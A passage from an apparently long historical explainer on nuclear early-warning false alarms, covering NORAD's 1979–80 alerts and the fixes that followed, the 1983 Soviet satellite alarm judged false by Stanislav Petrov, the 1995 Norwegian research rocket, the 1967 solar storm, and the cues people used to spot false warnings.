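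SAC could not fully check its warnings against direct sensor data, because the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles fed only NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles supposedly detected by those radars, its officers could look for them in the satellite data but had no direct radar feed to check. Dual phenomenology therefore protected them less against false data about intercontinental missiles than about submarine-launched ones.

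### What NORAD changed

The main fix for the 1979 failure was a separate test system, which NORAD had earlier been unable to afford. It cost $16 million and duplicated the functions of the Cheyenne Mountain computers at another site, with no electrical connection to them. It began limited operation on 29 September 1980. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because programmers no longer tested software on the live system. That conclusion is reasonable for the November failure, but the March errors began at a radar site and in the satellite network, and a copy of NORAD's computers would not have prevented either.

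After the June 1980 false alarms, NORAD immediately switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. The switch avoided the faulty multiplexer, but staff lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail. The Air Force Communications Command also checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected the wiring errors it found.

The new line-check message was probably the most valuable of the permanent changes. In the old format, changing a single bit could turn a message meaning "no missiles" into one meaning "200 missiles". NORAD replaced it with an ordinary communications test message that had no space for a number of missiles. A random error could still garble the new message, but was very unlikely to turn it into an attack warning.

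NORAD also added a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. Until then its staff had no way to see this, which is why their own display could be clear while SAC's showed 200 missiles. An alarm now sounded whenever an active warning message went out, and GAO reports that NORAD's commander had to release all such messages. This made it harder for a machine to send a false warning, but it also added a step before a true one could go out.

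Finally, new programs traced each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. NORAD combined this with a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by an agreed divisor and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. Real systems use a special kind of binary division, but the idea is the same with ordinary numbers. If the divisor is 97, the message 000 has a remainder of 0. If it arrives as 200, the receiver gets a remainder of 6 and rejects it.

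This kind of check catches only errors that occur after the sender calculates the remainder. If a bad chip turns 000 into 200 first, the sender will attach the matching remainder, 6, and the false message will pass. Tracing covers that earlier stage. Neither method would have stopped the 1979 scenario, because the computers would have correctly transmitted what somebody had fed into them.

### The night-time call to Brzezinski

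The most famous detail of these incidents has been attributed first to one and later to another. In a 1996 memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former CIA director Robert Gates recounts a story he heard from Brzezinski. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang once more with the news that no other warning system had detected a launch.

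In 2012 the Archive dated this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the Archive's 2020 update quotes Odom on that night's conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The figure of 2,200 also looks like a product of the faulty multiplexer, since it contains only 2s and 0s.

Odom did receive another documented call, at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, but that warning concerned a single missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive discusses the call in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Odom told Brzezinski about it afterwards in a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), so Brzezinski evidently hadn't been part of the call.

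Newspapers reported in November 1979 that nobody had notified top officials, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about this to Carter in a message quoted in a note to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. In 2012 the Archive treated the newspaper reports as misleading because of the call to Brzezinski. If that call came seven months later, in June 1980, the newspapers may have been right. Carter's complaint that he should have heard immediately also suggests that they were.

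Parts of Gates's story still don't fit the June incident. He blames exercise tapes, which were behind the November incident. The threat assessment conference on 3 June lasted only about eight minutes, and the command posts had decided the data were false before it began. Brzezinski's memo to Carter the next day, *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), doesn't mention a call. Odom may well have woken Brzezinski that night, but the claim that Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president rests on Gates's memory of what Brzezinski told him.

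## Why did Soviet satellites report missiles in 1983, and why did the duty officer disbelieve them?

Soviet ground radars could detect an American missile only after it rose above their horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detected the launch itself could extend this to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Soviet satellite system, Oko ("eye"), began limited service in 1978 and full combat duty in 1982. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, it reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

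As at Thule, the computer had misread a real signal.

### A view of the Earth's edge

Each Oko satellite circled the Earth twice a day on an elongated orbit. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) gives its altitude as about 600 km at the lowest point and 39,700 km at the highest. Satellites slow down as they climb, so each one spent hours high over the northern hemisphere, where it saw the American missile fields near the visible edge of the Earth. Each had a suitable view of the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The design allowed for nine, and Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven were working in September 1983.

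From this angle, a climbing missile soon appeared against black space instead of the bright Earth. Suppose that, seen from the missile, the satellite is at an angle e above the horizontal. The satellite's line of sight continues past the missile and slopes down towards the ground. It misses the ground only if the missile's height is greater than

R(1/cos e − 1)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. At 4 degrees that height is 16 km, which fits Forden's statement that missiles stood out after rising five or ten miles. At 12 degrees, the largest angle Podvig allows, it is 142 km.

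The slanting view also weakened reflected sunlight, because air absorbs some of the infrared. At 12 degrees, light from the ground crosses nearly five times as much air as it would going straight up.

Podvig argues that poor sensors were only one reason for this design. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, could have looked straight down at the United States, but from there it would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. Early Soviet satellites also lasted only about two years, and replacing them in geostationary orbit would have cost more.

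According to Podvig, the designers planned for several satellites to watch the same area so that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds were less likely to blind them all at once. This protected against missed launches, but much less against false alarms if one dazzled satellite could raise the alarm by itself.

### How sunlight could imitate a launch

Forden and colleagues propose that scattered high clouds lay above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field for intercontinental missiles. Clouds that high are above much of the air that would absorb their reflected light, so more of that light reaches space. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite Cosmos 1382 could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent far more light towards the satellite's infrared sensor.

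A perfect mirror reflecting the Sun looks over 40,000 times as bright as a white surface that scatters the same light evenly. Clouds are poor mirrors, but even a small mirror-like share of their reflection could be much brighter than the usual background. The satellite's slanting view was supposed to suppress sunlight, but it put the satellite in the path of the reflection. As different clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite in turn, the computer reported one launch after another.

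Forden and colleagues call this a "guess" and give no weather observations for that day. Their geometry also can't be quite right as described. They write that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom, continued into space, would have met the Sun. But just after midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, where the late-September Sun would have been about 40 degrees above the horizon. The satellite was also above Malmstrom's horizon, so the continued line would have gone into the ground.

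The Sun, the base and the satellite could still have lined up by compass direction, with the Sun to the south-southwest of the base and the satellite to the north-northeast. A level mirror would then have reflected the sunlight upward at 40 degrees, but the satellite was at most 12 degrees above the horizon. Cloud tops sloping about 15 degrees away from the Sun could have sent the light low enough to reach it, and so could ice crystals that scattered light forwards. Both are plausible, but the straight line described in many retellings is a simplification.

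There is better evidence that the effect exists. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), Forden discusses an image that an American warning satellite took in November 2006 while watching a rocket launch from California. Clouds near the Earth's edge look much brighter than in another image taken at local noon, because the Sun, the Earth and the satellite had almost lined up. The image exaggerates their brightness by adding up several hundred seconds of light. Forden suggests that a storm front crossing the edge of the Earth could light up one thundercloud after another and so resemble a moving missile.

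### What the Russian investigators concluded

The fullest Russian testimony is in Pozdeev's *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility", 2019), a book honouring General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces. It includes recollections by Votintsev and two other officers, and none of the three mentions clouds over Malmstrom.

Yevgeny Gavrilin, a member of the commission that investigated the alarm, writes that the alarm occurred as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night. He compares this to driving out of a dim tunnel and being briefly unable to see. His remedy was to collect data on many such crossings and "teach" the software to allow for them. Votintsev also blames this line, and adds that the software wasn't ready for heightened solar activity. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that couldn't properly handle reflections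 from the Sun.

In all the accounts, sunlight caused the alarm and the software wasn't prepared for it, but the accounts differ on how the light did it. A reflection from clouds is a different fault from a detector having trouble adjusting to a change in brightness, even if both could happen near the equinox.

Gavrilin's account of the inquiry gives reason not to treat its physical explanation as settled. The investigators couldn't inspect the satellite and had only the data it had transmitted. Votintsev's officers wanted to blame the equipment and its software, while the designer's representatives wanted to blame the crew. Gavrilin, who represented the department that had ordered the system, argued with Votintsev for three days and nights. They then haggled over the wording and signed.

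The alarm probably occurred on the night of 25–26 September 1983. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the unit and came to the command post that night, gives that date, as do accounts based on interviews with the duty officer. Votintsev places the alarm in July, when an explanation based on the equinox wouldn't work, but he probably misremembered. He also recalls a report of a mass launch, whereas Sobinov describes launches of single missiles.

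### Petrov's reasons

The duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow, was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He was an engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), but also took regular shifts. He decided within five minutes that the alarm was false. He explained why in interviews years later, when he already knew he had been right, and gave several separate reasons.

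**Five missiles were too few.** Petrov had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive. "You can do little damage with just five missiles," he said in an interview that Forden quotes. This was a good argument against a planned first strike, which would have had to destroy Soviet missiles before they could be used. It was a weaker argument against an accidental or unauthorised launch. The satellites might also have spotted only the first few missiles of a larger attack, since the count was still rising as he watched.

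The argument also depended on luck, because the number of missiles on the screen was unrelated to American plans. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, it depended on how many clouds caught the light. Forden notes that if the glint had produced hundreds of detections, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. NORAD's simulated mass raid of 1979 would have looked real by Petrov's test.

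Petrov had good grounds to distrust the system, which was new and unreliable. Podvig reports that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, which destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the designers removed the charges in 1983. But these failures cause missed launches, and they are little evidence of how often a working satellite reports false ones. Petrov's experience with the software was more relevant. Even so, general distrust of the system would have counted just as heavily against a true alarm.

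A case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, describes a more specific clue. The console rated the warning's reliability at 3, the highest level, which made Petrov suspicious because the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability" in those conditions. If he remembered this correctly, he had noticed a contradiction in the machine's own output, as NORAD's staff did in 1960 when the top alarm level came with no predicted impacts. Unlike the missile count, this clue would have been just as useful if the screen had shown 500 missiles. The case study doesn't explain why the rating should have been impossible.

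According to the same study, Petrov checked other Oko satellites and their readings matched the first satellite's. This is hard to reconcile with a glint seen by Cosmos 1382 alone, since satellites in different places would rarely catch the same reflection at once. Either the account of matching readings is wrong, more than one satellite was affected, or the error arose in software on the ground.

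Petrov also cited the lack of any detection by ground radars as a reason to disbelieve the alarm, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. But the radars couldn't have detected a missile for roughly the first 15 minutes of its 30-minute flight, and Petrov made up his mind in under five. They would have detected nothing by then whether or not the attack was real, so the lack of a detection was not evidence of a false alarm when he decided, though it became good evidence later. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellite alarm.

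One possible exception was a radar near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, in the Far East, which the Soviet Union had added to its warning network in July 1983. It bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and could sometimes detect launches in the United States as they happened. Votintsev gives its estimated chance of detection as 0.1 to 0.2 for one missile, 0.4 to 0.5 for a group and nearly 1 for a mass launch. If Petrov had thought an attack by five missiles was as likely as not, and this radar had been covering Montana and detected nothing, the probability of an attack would have fallen from 50 percent to between 33 and 38 percent, which is useful but hardly decisive. However, the radar was mainly following test launches from California, and none of these accounts mentions that Petrov consulted it.

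**The operators reported no missiles.** Oko's satellites carried smaller telescopes that sent wide-angle infrared and visible pictures to the ground. Podvig describes these as an auxiliary channel for the operators. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalls that a group of "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles, but that they were "only a support service". They may have been watching these pictures, since the satellites detected missiles with telescopes and not radar. Sobinov confirms that Petrov took his crew's reports into account.

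The visual check could have been the best evidence available in the first five minutes, because the pictures didn't depend on the program that had raised the alarm. But seeing no missile would be evidence against an attack only if the operators could have seen a real launch. Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check. That explanation is strange, because the satellite was looking from space for a missile above the clouds, though glare or the boundary between day and night might have had the same effect.

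Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and later put the odds at "50/50", yet he firmly told his superiors that the alarm was false. His report makes more sense as a choice based on the consequences of each possible mistake. If he wrongly called the alarm false, the radars would expose the mistake in about ten minutes, but half the warning time would be gone. If he wrongly confirmed it, his superiors might act before anyone could correct him.

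The duty officer had reasons to hesitate because he knew about war plans and the system's faults, but he could not tell from this knowledge that sunlight was the cause. A language model might also be able to supply such knowledge.

### How far did the alarm get?

Forden and colleagues think the computers may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered people there calling him for information. They also write that he "took no action", and in many retellings he kept the warning to himself. A note added to Peace Magazine's reprint of their article, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), states as fact that the alarm was sent automatically. Podvig returned to the question in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), on his blog Russian strategic nuclear forces.

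| Account | Where the alarm went |
| --- | --- |
| Votintsev, in Pozdeev | Petrov kept it from the warning system's command post, one level up |
| Sobinov, in Pozdeev | It reached that command post, and Petrov then reported that it was false |
| Gavrilin, in Pozdeev | It never reached the country's main command posts |
| Added note in Peace Magazine | It went automatically to the General Staff |
| Podvig's 2022 post | The computer sent it up the chain of command automatically |

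Sobinov's account of the first step is the most convincing, because he was in charge of the unit and his account fits Petrov's own statement, reported by the Sun Journal, that he called his superiors and told them there was no attack. It is also compatible with Gavrilin's account if the alarm went up one level and stopped there. It remains uncertain whether the General Staff received the alarm.

Petrov's role was therefore probably to contradict a warning that had already been sent. This still took some nerve. Podvig notes that Oko's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork. Forden wrote in a 2008 post that Petrov was court-martialled, but Sobinov recalls Votintsev saying that Petrov had acted competently.

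Accounts differ on how close the Soviet Union came to launching. Votintsev writes that the false report could have led the leadership to order a nuclear strike. Podvig, who had co-written the 2000 article calling the incident "all but disastrous", now thinks this very unlikely. At least three levels of command sat above Petrov's centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that somebody at one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if nobody had, he argues, the leadership would at most have responded to a warning alone with a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate, because Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

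Podvig's argument is more detailed than Votintsev's, and Votintsev had reason to stress how much depended on his forces. But Podvig's argument rests on what Soviet plans required, and nobody knows how leaders would have applied those plans when frightened. Three weeks before the false alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board after mistaking it for an American spy plane. A preliminary command would also have removed one barrier to a launch while both sides were watching each other for signs of preparation.

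### A second viewing angle

Engineers rewrote the program that was supposed to filter out reflections, as Gavrilin had argued they should. In machine-learning terms, this brought the crossing between day and night inside the system's distribution. The change would help with similar glints, but not necessarily with other light sources that nobody had recorded.

The other repair depended less on recognizing glints. In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546, which by May was in geostationary orbit above the Atlantic at 24 degrees west. Forden and colleagues infer that it was meant to give a second view of the missile fields, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

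They call the two viewing angles "very different", while Podvig writes that the new satellite saw launches at "exactly the same angle" as the others. Both descriptions can be right. The new satellite was the same type and also needed to see missiles against space, so it too looked past the edge of the Earth. But it looked from almost due east of Malmstrom, while the others looked from somewhere over northern Europe. The Sun can't be in the right place to cause a mirror-like reflection towards both at once. Malmstrom is also slightly beyond the horizon from 24 degrees west, so clouds over the base would have been out of sight, and a missile would have come into view after climbing about 45 km.

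This was weaker corroboration than dual phenomenology, because both satellites detected infrared light and a shared software error could have produced false readings in both. But it was faster, since a second satellite could confirm or contradict a launch within minutes, before the radars could detect any missiles.

The protection ended when the satellites failed. Russia's only geostationary warning satellite stopped working in March 1999, and the country didn't launch a replacement until August 2001. During part of that time, there were almost five hours a day when none of its satellites could detect an American launch.

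## Why did Russia take a research rocket for a missile in 1995?

At 06:24 UTC on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. They wanted to study a fountain of charged particles that rises from the upper atmosphere thousands of miles into space, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*. A Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected the rocket. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) concludes that the warning system then almost certainly raised an alarm.

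Unlike in the earlier cases, which involved no missiles, a large rocket was climbing over the Norwegian Sea in 1995, and Russia misidentified what kind it was.

### Why it looked like a Trident

The radar's resolution was too low to show the size of the rocket's stages. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that a computer instead compared their positions and speeds with stored data on missiles, and the closest match was the Trident, which American submarines carry. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, reproduces the planned flight:

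| Seconds after launch | Event | Height (km) | Speed (km/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | Third stage burns out | 58 | 2.5 |
| 65 | Nosecone comes off | 79 | 2.4 |
| 70 | Third stage separates | 90 | 2.3 |
| 74 | Fourth stage ignites | 99 | 2.3 |
| 93 | Fourth stage burns out | 156 | 4.7 |
| 698 | Highest point | 1,383 | 1.5 |
| 1,342 | Impact | 0 | not given |

Olenegorsk is about 730 km from Andøya. If the radar's lowest beam pointed two degrees above the horizontal, the curve of the Earth would have hidden everything below about 70 km, including the firing of the first three stages. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction of what came into view next, the empty third stage trailed behind the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then reached the height and speed of a Trident burning its second stage, and the nosecone came off at about the same point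 as a Trident's would.

The rocket matched a Trident less closely in other respects. Its fourth stage more than doubled its speed in under 19 seconds, while a Trident's second stage burns for about a minute. A Trident would also have fired a third stage, but the Black Brant had no stages left. None of the accounts mentions anyone noticing either difference. Forden and colleagues think the computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at the signatures they describe, but they infer this from the physics, as Russia has never released the official details.

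The rocket was alarming because its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow, even though a single missile heading north, away from Russia, would have been an odd way to start a war. A nuclear explosion on that route could have hidden the American missiles from Russian radars. According to Postol, X-rays from the explosion knock electrons off air molecules 60 to 80 km up, creating a layer that absorbs radar waves. Russian radars were especially vulnerable because they used low frequencies, which warheads reflect strongly and which the designers had chosen for that reason. Postol maps the blackout from a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 1,350 km, close to the top of the research rocket's planned path.

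### Where the launch notice stopped

Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch five weeks earlier, in a letter to the embassies in Oslo dated 21 December 1994. The letter gave the type of rocket, the launch site and the areas where each stage would fall. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said no reply was necessary, so Norway couldn't tell from the lack of a reply whether the news had reached the Russian authorities.

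In *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*, McKevitt (2026) quotes the Norwegian scientist Kolbjørn Adolfsen, who gave the date of the message as 14 December. He may have misremembered, or there may have been an earlier message.

The information had to go from the Russian embassy to the foreign ministry in Moscow, then to the military and finally to the radar crews. Chatham House reports one claim that an error at the ministry kept it from the General Staff, and another, by the US senator Pat Roberts, that it "got lost in the mail".

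The first claim is more likely. The letter only had to cross Oslo to reach the Russian embassy. According to McKevitt, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman said five days after the launch that the Norwegians had followed normal procedure, which would be strange if the ministry believed they had sent nothing. But his statement doesn't prove that the ministry had the letter before the launch. Podvig says only that the radar's operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, probably never received it.

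The Oslo Nuclear Project, which has built a classroom simulation from Norwegian archival documents collected by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, states that Norway had notified the Russian authorities of the launch. Norwegian files can show what notice Norway sent, but Russian files would probably be needed to show who failed to pass it on.

It's also possible that the notice reached someone in the military who saw nothing unusual in it. The Nuclear Museum counts 607 earlier Norwegian research rockets since 1962, all much smaller. Adolfsen said this was the first rocket to study the northern lights from so high up. The letter mentioned the four stages but not how high the rocket would fly.

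Even a crew that had the letter would have had some doubt, because it gave a launch period of 27 days with a seven-hour window each day, or 189 hours in all for a 22-minute flight. The scientists couldn't be more exact because they were waiting for the right conditions in the sky. Deehr lists their launch criteria in *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*, including green arcs of aurora against a red background. A submarine could have fired a missile during the same 189 hours. The letter's list of impact areas was more useful, because an officer or a program could have checked the rocket's track against it.

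Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards, according to Podvig. Chatham House notes that the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on announcing missile launches didn't apply because the flight was scientific. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed in 1987 to set up centres for exchanging such notices, but Norway and Russia had no equivalent and still have none.

### How tracking narrowed the possibilities

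While a rocket's engine is running, an observer can't know where the rocket will land, because more thrust will carry it further. This is why a missile's threat fan is so wide early in its flight. For example, the Norwegian letter gave predicted impact points about 460 km north of the launch site for the third stage and more than 1,800 km north for the fourth. Less than 19 seconds of extra thrust accounted for nearly all of that difference.

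Once the last engine stops, the rocket coasts, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from errors in measuring its motion. As a rough guide:

impact error ≈ velocity error × remaining flight time

Suppose the radar's velocity estimate is off by 100 m/s with 900 seconds of flight left. The predicted impact point could then be wrong by 90 km. If more tracking reduces the velocity error to 10 m/s with 600 seconds left, the impact error falls to 6 km. On the Black Brant's planned flight, those moments came about seven and twelve minutes after launch.

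The rocket's direction was much more informative than its range. The Nuclear Museum quotes Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning service, as saying that on the best trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 km, "the distance to Moscow". Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, almost exactly as far as the rocket was due to fly on its steep path north, so its range couldn't rule out an attack on the capital. But three minutes after launch, the rocket should have been more than 200 km north of Andøya and still moving away. PBS Frontline's *a close call* says that the objects on the radar seemed to be heading for Moscow, which could have been true only very briefly, if at all.

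An officer at the warning station later told the newspaper Izvestia that the rocket's path pointed towards Spitsbergen, the largest island of Norway's Svalbard archipelago, and so required no extraordinary action (quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History*, 2020). McKevitt writes that the rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen, but NASA says it flew over Svalbard and landed on the polar ice cap. The impact point predicted in the letter was about 600 km beyond Spitsbergen and 700 km from the nearest Russian land, so even a 90 km error would not have brought the rocket down on Russia.

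That did not settle whether the rocket was meant to blind the radars, because such a weapon would explode high above the Earth before reaching its predicted impact point. This may be why, as Forden and colleagues report, Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point. The best evidence against a blinding attack came from Russia's satellites, which monitored the American missile fields and detected no launches, so there was no land-based attack for the explosion to hide. But the satellites couldn't reliably detect missiles from submarines, and no Russian radar or satellite covered a Trident attack from the Pacific.

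### Two American alerts with the same problem

American officers had already faced both difficulties, mistaking one flying object for another and not knowing where a real missile would land.

The false launch and impact report that Hart and Goldwater list for 3 October 1979 came from the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, which had picked up a falling rocket body. When an object is that close to leaving orbit, a small error in its measured speed can make it look like a missile. If the radar underestimates the speed of an object in a circular orbit 150 km up by 45 m/s, or about 0.6 percent, the calculated path reaches the ground on the far side of the Earth. Predicting an impact therefore wasn't absurd, but the rocket body had not just been launched.

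When Soviet submarines fired missiles from the Kuril Islands on 15 March 1980, the system correctly detected them, but it was unclear where one of them would land, and its threat fan stretched as far as Oregon. The missiles were SS-N-6s, with a maximum range of about 3,000 km. They could reach the western end of Alaska's Aleutian chain, but Oregon is more than 5,000 km from the Kurils. Either the system hadn't yet identified the type of missile, or it drew the fan without using that type's maximum range.

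Knowing the missile's type could have narrowed the fan of possible impact points in 1980. In 1995, the computer wrongly labelled the rocket a Trident, which made its impact point harder to predict because a Trident might still have had a stage to fire and several warheads to release.

### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", arguing that no leader had previously opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what looked like a real threat. The Russian briefcase, the Cheget, connects the president to the military leadership and can transmit his authorisation. Podvig told Russia Matters in 2020 that he would rate the danger at 3 out of 10.

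Much of the disagreement is about whether the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin while the rocket was still flying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* gives the most detailed account in which it did. A duty general sent the radar operators' alert to the highest level, activating the nuclear briefcases of Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three followed the flight on their terminals, and the nuclear forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The three realised the mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

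Yeltsin himself said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". But he had reasons to say so. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak and that the rocket let him remind the world of his nuclear weapons. According to Izvestia, the officers who ran the warning system also wanted to prove their worth, because the missile forces were trying to take over the system.

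Podvig now thinks the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but not Yeltsin. He reports that no well-informed source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day. He also cites a private message from Bruce Blair, which outsiders can't check, as evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. He finds it plausible that they staged the scene. Ten years after the launch, though, he wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command.

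Many retellings don't help settle the question. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) presents the opening of the briefcases as fact, but wrongly says that Russian news didn't report the incident for a week. The Interfax news agency reported at 13:46 GMT the same day, more than seven hours after the launch, that Russia had shot down an incoming missile. Podvig notes that this was impossible because Russia had no missile defences in the region. Interfax corrected the story about an hour later. Its report caused the hour of public alarm that McKevitt describes, long after the rocket had landed. Blair himself told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the false alarm might have been a scare tactic, a rumour started by the radar detection or the work of a crank.

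Even if Yeltsin opened the briefcase, that alone wouldn't have brought Russia close to launching. The Federation of American Scientists says that Russia planned to launch on warning, which would have left only minutes to decide. Podvig argues, as he does about 1983, that the leadership could have issued at most the preliminary command, which is not an order to launch. There is no account of Yeltsin issuing it.

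Podvig also describes an earlier alarm that certainly reached the top of the military command. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran training data on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The data showed an attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had started the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

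This makes Podvig's low rating more convincing than Pry's, though it depends on commanders following the procedure and on relations between the two countries at the time. Wright points out that those relations were good in January 1995 and that Russian commanders doubted from the start that they were seeing an attack. In a crisis, they would have had less reason to doubt the same radar track.

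## Which cues did people use, and how often do people miss them?

The people who recognised these false alarms used six kinds of cue. A reading may be physically impossible for the thing it seems to show, or a second source may fail to confirm it. Its parts may be inconsistent with each other, or it may come from a doubtful source. The attack it seems to show may serve no purpose, or the reading may change over time in a way that a real attack wouldn't.

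In the table, "recorded" means the cue appears in documents from the time or in official histories based on them. "Recalled" means somebody described it afterwards, often decades later. "Inferred" means the evidence existed, but there is no account of anyone using it.

| Incident | Physical impossibility | Missing corroboration | Incoherent pattern | Doubtful provenance | Implausible purpose | Change over time |
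| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, 1960 | Echo delay too long for a missile (inferred) | No intelligence of an attack (recalled) | Top alarm level, no impact points (recorded) | Transmitter test (recalled) | Khrushchev in New York (recalled) | Echoes climbed too slowly (inferred) |
| Solar storm, 1967 | – | – | – | Forecasters traced the noise to the Sun (recalled) | – | – |
| Simulated raid, November 1979 | – | Sensors showed no missiles (recorded) | – | – | – | – |
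| Test data, 6 March 1980 | – | – | – | Staff knew a test was under way (recorded) | – | – |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | – | Sensors showed no missiles (recorded) | Displays disagreed (recorded) | Missiles appeared only in data from NORAD (inferred) | – | Numbers changed at random (recorded) |
| Sunlight, 1983 | – | Crew saw no missiles (recalled) | Reliability rating too high (recalled) | System new and faulty (recalled) | Too few missiles (recalled) | – |
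| Research rocket, 1995 | Last stage burned too briefly for a Trident (inferred) | Satellites saw no launches (inferred) | – | Launch notice, probably not received (inferred) | One missile, heading north (inferred) | Path led away from Russia (recalled) |

Missing corroboration is the cue with the best evidence behind it. Hart and Goldwater report that after June 1980, SAC required its duty officer, under most conditions, to check for corroboration by comparing NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

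The evidence for implausible purpose is much weaker. Khrushchev's visit and Petrov's five missiles are the best-known cues, but neither appears in a document from the time. Both may still be true. All six recorded entries come from the American system, whose papers are largely public, so the difference in evidence partly reflects which archives are open. But people who know how a story ended tend to remember the reasons that supported that outcome. Chatham House suggests that Petrov probably reached his answer without being aware of choosing it. It also quotes him telling Time in 2015 that "we built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms", which is hard to reconcile with the distrust he described elsewhere.

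Nobody is known to have used physical impossibility as a cue. The evidence was available in 1960 and 1995, but using it meant measuring an echo's delay or a rocket's burn time within seconds, which is easier for a computer than for a frightened officer.

### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, an enormous radio burst from the Sun swamped the echoes at all three BMEWS radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, with noise, so the radars seemed to be under electronic attack. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues write in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016) that commanders regarded full-scale jamming of such radars as a potential act of war.

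The usual cues didn't help here. A jammed radar can't show whether missiles are coming, so the absence of missiles on the screen was not evidence that none were coming. The screen also showed no attack that could be checked for flaws.

The answer came from Air Force weather officers, a few of whom had been sent to study solar physics after Sputnik. By 1967 a small solar forecasting centre was working around the clock inside NORAD's mountain complex. CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert* reports that observers had seen a major flare in visible light and that an observatory in Massachusetts had measured unprecedented radio emissions. When the command post asked whether anything was happening on the Sun, the forecaster Arnold Snyder remembers answering, "Yes, half the sun has blown away." The observations were evidence against Soviet jamming, because a jammer aimed at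 the northern radars was unlikely to show up on a solar telescope in Massachusetts.

The Sun could blind a radar that wasn't pointing at it. Radio engineers express noise as a temperature:

T = SA / 2k

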